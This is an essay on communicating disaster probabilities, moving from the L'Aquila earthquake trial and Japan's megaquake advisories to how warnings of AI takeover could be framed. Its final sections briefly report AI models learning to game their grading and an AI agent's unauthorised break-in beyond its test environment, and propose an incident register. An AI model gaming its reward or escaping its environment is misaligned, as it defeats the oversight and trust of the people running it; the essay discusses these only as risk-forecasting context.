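At the hour-long meeting on 31 March, someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703. The seismologist Enzo Boschi answered that this was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. The panel concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes a "sure precursor" of a strong one.

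That was true, but it only ruled out a prediction, and the people of L'Aquila needed a forecast. One had been available since 1988, when the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks were followed by a major earthquake within several days. The panel also said little about the city's buildings. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, had compiled a survey in 1999 that rated more than 550 of L'Aquila's masonry buildings at medium to high risk of collapse.

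The public heard a much more comforting message. Earlier that day, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television reporter that there was "no danger" and that scientists considered the steady release of energy favourable. He agreed when the reporter suggested a glass of wine. Broadcasters used this interview, and the panel did not issue its usual written statement. Many residents came away believing there wouldn't be an earthquake, although the scientists had said that nobody could predict one.

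Late in the evening of 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock hit the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered that his father used to take the family outside to sleep after any tremor. But he told Hall that the official assurances persuaded him to keep his wife and daughter indoors. At 3:32 the next morning, the magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building. It killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter.

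### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the charge was that they had assessed the risk poorly and given false reassurance, which prosecutors said had contributed to 29 of the deaths. More than 5,000 scientists signed a protest letter that mistakenly described the charge as failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

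In October 2012, a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the scientists. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths, cleared him over the other 16 and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

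The appeal judges accepted that reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but they held only De Bernardinis responsible for it. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports the judges' finding that the scientists had no reason to think the swarm had raised the danger, because it was only after L'Aquila that seismologists began to take seriously the idea that small earthquakes trigger larger ones. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia disagreed, saying that 99 swarms out of 100 lead to nothing but that a swarm is still an important warning sign.

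Mulargia seems to be right about the science, since Grandori's estimate was 21 years old at the time of the meeting, but giving poor scientific advice is not necessarily a crime. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, saw no merit in the prosecution, although he also thought officials had communicated the risk badly.

The trial may have discouraged the openness that was missing in L'Aquila. Boschi told Hall that he used to answer journalists' questions but that scientists now "have to shut up". If they do, people will get their information from amateurs like Giuliani. ANSA (2024) also reported that a civil court had found seven of the victims at fault for their own deaths, although experts had played down the danger.

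### Publishing on quiet days too

The international commission made several recommendations for avoiding a repeat:

- The government should publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including when they are low.
- Seismologists should keep testing every model behind those probabilities against new earthquakes.
- An independent panel of experts should interpret the models and assess any amateur predictions.
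- Officials should decide in advance which actions they will take at which probability, and publish the rules.

Publishing the figures continuously lets people compare today's figure with those from ordinary days and see whether it is unusual. It also makes it harder for officials to time an announcement to calm people down, because the figures come out whether or not they want them to.

Like some volcanologists, the commission wanted scientists to supply probabilities and officials to set the rules for acting on them. *Scientists on Trial*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes an essay in which Jordan makes the same case. One weakness of the commission's plan is that the panel would report to the head of civil protection. Bertolaso held that post when he arranged his "media move", and he also appointed the commission. Publishing the probabilities directly would be a better safeguard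 than having a panel report to an official under pressure to reassure people.

The commission did not exaggerate what short-term forecasts can do. Nobody had convincingly shown that these forecasts protect people better than long-term hazard maps do, and strict building codes and retrofits of old buildings save more lives. But L'Aquila had no time left to rebuild, and spending a night outdoors would have been a very small burden.

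### One chance in a hundred

Japan introduced advisories for its north-eastern coast in December 2022 because of the 2011 Tohoku disaster. It issues one after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in or near the zone where much larger ones could start. The Cabinet Office's *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), a leaflet for residents, puts the chance that a much larger earthquake will follow within a week at about one in a hundred. In an ordinary week the chance is about one in a thousand.

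To make the estimate, researchers list past earthquakes worldwide that would have met the trigger and count how many came shortly before a much larger one nearby. If 15 of 1,500 did, the estimate would be 1%. Chance alone could easily make that count 8 or 22, so the true figure might be about 0.5% or 1.5%. Using worldwide data also assumes that Japan's plate boundary behaves like the others.

The leaflet describes two local cases in which a larger earthquake followed. In 1963, a magnitude 8.5 came about 18 hours after a magnitude 7.0, and in 2011, a magnitude 9.0 came two days after a magnitude 7.3. The leaflet gives the one-in-a-hundred chance of a larger earthquake alongside these examples, which on their own would suggest that such earthquakes are a reliable warning.

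The advisory lasts a week because the government doesn't expect people to stay on alert for longer, but the danger fades gradually. If it falls in inverse proportion to the time since the first earthquake, as the rate of aftershocks roughly does, the second week as a whole is about as dangerous as the second day. The leaflet tells readers to stay alert after the week ends, but some may still think the end of the advisory means the danger has passed.

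The government asks people to carry on with work and school, keep shoes and an emergency bag by the bed, and be ready to leave at once if they feel shaking. It does not ask them to evacuate in advance. By the cost-loss rule, precautions this small are worth taking at a 1% probability, but a week-long evacuation of the coast probably is not. The government estimates that, in the worst case, a magnitude 9 earthquake there would kill about 199,000 people, and that preparation could reduce the damage by about 80%.

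The first advisory followed a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025. The prime minister said that a large earthquake was more likely than normal but not certain, and explained what people should do over the following week (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae on the Earthquake*, 2025). She gave no figure. The week passed without a larger earthquake. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026 led to a second advisory, covering 182 municipalities, which the government lifted after a week (Jiji Press, *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*, 2026).

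A fixed threshold leaves officials little room to delay a warning or play it down, but some cases will fall just short of any threshold. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8, 2025* (2025) notes that a magnitude 6.9 earthquake had struck nearby a month before the December earthquake. The earlier earthquake was slightly too small to trigger an advisory.

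### Panic buying, then calm

Japan has a separate system for the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off its southern coast. It issued the first advisory there in August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. People rushed to buy emergency food, organisers cancelled events and some businesses closed. The Associated Press, in a report published in Newsday, attributed this reaction to the ambiguity of the warning. According to officials cited in the same report, residents reacted calmly to the north-eastern advisory 16 months later.

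Any of several differences could explain the calmer response in December 2025. The 2024 advisory was the first of its kind, covered a different and much more populous coast, and came during the summer holidays, when many people had travel plans to cancel. By December 2025, the public had also seen one advisory expire without a disaster. The calmer response therefore does not establish that the government had learned to word its warnings better.

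Calm doesn't necessarily mean that an advisory worked, because people who ignored it would look just as calm as those who packed a bag, checked their route to higher ground and went back to work. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask residents what they thought the chance was and what they did that week, and compare their answers with those of people just outside the advisory area. Without such evidence, the government can say that the second advisory caused less disruption, but not that it left people better prepared.

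### Two answers for the Nankai Trough

The government also publishes a long-term probability for a Nankai earthquake, which it used to give as about 80% within 30 years. That figure relied partly on old records of how far the ground rose in past earthquakes at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. In the model used, a bigger rise means a longer wait until the next earthquake. Researchers re-examined the records and found the measurements too uncertain to support a single figure. In September 2025, the Earthquake Research Committee replaced the 80% figure with "60 to 90% or higher".

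The committee also published a second estimate of 20–50%, from a model that uses only the dates of past earthquakes. It could not determine scientifically which model was better, but it recommended emphasising the higher range to encourage people to prepare. That may be good policy, but it is a decision about public behaviour, and the international commission wanted to keep such decisions separate from the science. The lower estimate can easily be left out. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*, for example, gives only the higher one.

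The probability of a disaster can be high over 30 years but very low this week. If the danger is spread evenly, 60% over 30 years is about 0.06% a week, and 90% is about 0.15%. A 1% chance for the coming week would then be about seven times the usual danger, even in the 90% case, but someone who had earlier heard "90%" might think the danger had fallen.

In November 2026, an earthquake injured 24 people in Aichi and Shizuoka, two prefectures that a Nankai earthquake would also affect. An expert panel found no sign that the likelihood of a Nankai earthquake had risen. Its chairman, Naoshi Hirata, added that one could still happen, a warning that De Bernardinis had left out in L'Aquila. However, News On Japan also quotes Hirata as saying that the Aichi earthquake "will not lead to" a Nankai one, a prediction that the panel's finding did not support.

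### When nothing happens

Someone who lived on the north-eastern coast for 80 years would see about 40 advisories, at a rate of one every two years. If each advisory means a 1% chance of a larger earthquake, that person has about a 67% chance of never seeing one follow. Officials therefore worry that people will stop listening.

Studies of weather warnings disagree about how often false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12–29%. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents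 thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people in South Carolina left home for a hurricane.

Deaths are the more important outcome, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as how hard their tornadoes are to detect. Surveys partly avoid this problem but rely on people to report their own behaviour accurately. The evidence suggests that false alarms can do harm, but it does not suggest that people stop responding after one or two. None of these studies tested warnings about events that fail to happen 99 times in 100.

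Warnings may work better if they give the probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. Slightly reducing false alarms did little to improve their decisions, but telling them the probability of frost helped. People who know that the chance of a disaster is 1% have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

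Warnings issued by mistake are different from warnings about unlikely events. On 16 October 2026, Japan's automatic early-warning system told people in northern and central Japan to expect violent shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 deep under Kamchatka in Russia, and the strongest shaking in Japan was barely noticeable. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes and apologised. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* traces the error to two malfunctions, which the agency had repaired by 17 November.

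The agency was right to apologise when its system reported something false, but it has no reason to apologise when a 1% advisory expires without the event it warned of. If it treated every such advisory as a mistake, the public would learn to do the same. Two advisories that expire this way are very weak evidence that the 1% is accurate, since it would take 29 to reject even a figure of 10%.

### "A high risk" within three years

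In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 partly support the first step of this argument, but they don't support any particular date.

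The statement has a clear deadline, which many warnings about AI lack, but no numerical probability. One listener might take "high" to mean 10%, which is high for a catastrophe, and another might take it to mean 80%. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, the first listener will think Christiano may well have been right, and the second will think he was probably wrong.

Christiano had earlier put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, in *My views on "doom"* (2023), but without a deadline. Nobody can tell from the two statements whether his estimate has risen, or by how much, because a 22% chance of a takeover at any time could be consistent with almost any lower probability for the next three years.

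Surveys of experts provide numbers, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked different groups of researchers about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10% when it was about people being unable to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered each question, but a gap this large suggests that many answers were rough impressions.

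AI companies' risk reports have a better basis, because they draw on tests of particular models, but they tend to give the result in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, for example, rated the catastrophic risk from its July models as low in its August 2026 report. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The difference matters because a large company may make many such judgements a year, and ten models that each carried a 0.1% risk would together carry about 1%.

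| Statement | Probability | Period | Basis | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's north-eastern advisory | About 1%, up from 0.1% | One week | Past earthquakes worldwide | Be ready to leave at once |
| Christiano, 2026 | "High" | Three years | An argument about training | Not part of the statement |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | None | Personal judgement | Not part of the estimate |
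| Survey of AI researchers | 5% or 10% | None in these two questions | Personal judgements | Not part of the survey |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | "Low" | While the models are in use | Tests, some of them unpublished | Rely on the company's safeguards |

A company that publishes a report like Anthropic's is also in a position like Bertolaso's, since it has a reason to play down the danger it assesses. As people repeat "low risk" outside the report, they become more likely to take it to mean "no danger". Publishing a numerical estimate of the risk would make that mistake harder.

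### An advisory full of blanks

Rewritten in the form of a Japanese advisory, Christiano's warning would look like this:

> On [date], [an event that meets a published criterion] occurred. In the past, an AI takeover has followed such events within three years about [number] times in 100. In an ordinary three-year period, the probability is [number]. Until November 2029, [who] should [take which precautions]. A takeover may not happen, and one could still happen after November 2029.

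Only the deadline comes from Christiano's statement, but some of the other blanks would be easy to fill. He could replace "high" with a number, as he did in 2023, and make it conditional by giving one figure if companies carry on as they are and another if governments restrict them. He could also say whom he wants to act. Residents can prepare for an earthquake by putting shoes by the bed, but they have no equivalent precaution against an AI takeover, so the advice would have to be for developers and governments.

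Deciding what should trigger a warning is harder. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, but nobody had published a rule beforehand that such an event would lead to a warning. Without a rule, people who are already worried can call for a warning after any bad incident, and companies can always decide that none is needed. Developers and governments could agree on a rule now, for instance that any unauthorised break-in by an AI agent leads to a public assessment within a week.

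People can't settle the two numbers about the past by agreement, because there has never been an AI takeover. The missing base rate matters most. If an incident multiplied the odds of a takeover by ten, a three-year probability of 0.1% would rise to about 1%, but one of 5% would rise to about 34%. In Japan, forecasters can get the starting probability from a count of ordinary weeks, but for AI takeover people have to use their own judgement, and they disagree about what the starting probability is.

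The survey of researchers cannot fill the gap. Another group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that humans will go extinct or permanently lose power within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.15% for every three years, but hardly anyone expects the danger to be constant. Someone who thinks the next decade is decisive could accept the 5% and still put most of it before 2036. The 5% is also a measure of belief, unlike Japan's 0.1%, which is based on how often earthquakes have happened.

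An advisory for AI break-ins would have far fewer unknowns. The trigger could be an agent leaving its test environment and entering an outside system. A register of incidents would show how often the same model or a similar one committed a second break-in within 30 days, and how often a break-in happened in an ordinary month. After an advisory, developers of similar models could cut off internet access during tests for the month, and companies that host AI tools could replace passwords and access keys. The first estimates would be rough: if a second break-in had followed 3 of the first 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They would improve with each case, as the Japanese figure can with each magnitude 7 earthquake.

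The body that runs the register should publish the monthly figure even when it is low, so that people learn what is normal and nobody has to call a special meeting to reassure them. Public warnings in the Japanese form can therefore be used for AI incidents that happen repeatedly, but only part of the form applies to AI takeover. People who warn of a takeover can and should give a number, a deadline and a request, so that others can compare their estimates and hold them to what they said. But they cannot give a base rate, so they should say that the number is a personal judgement.
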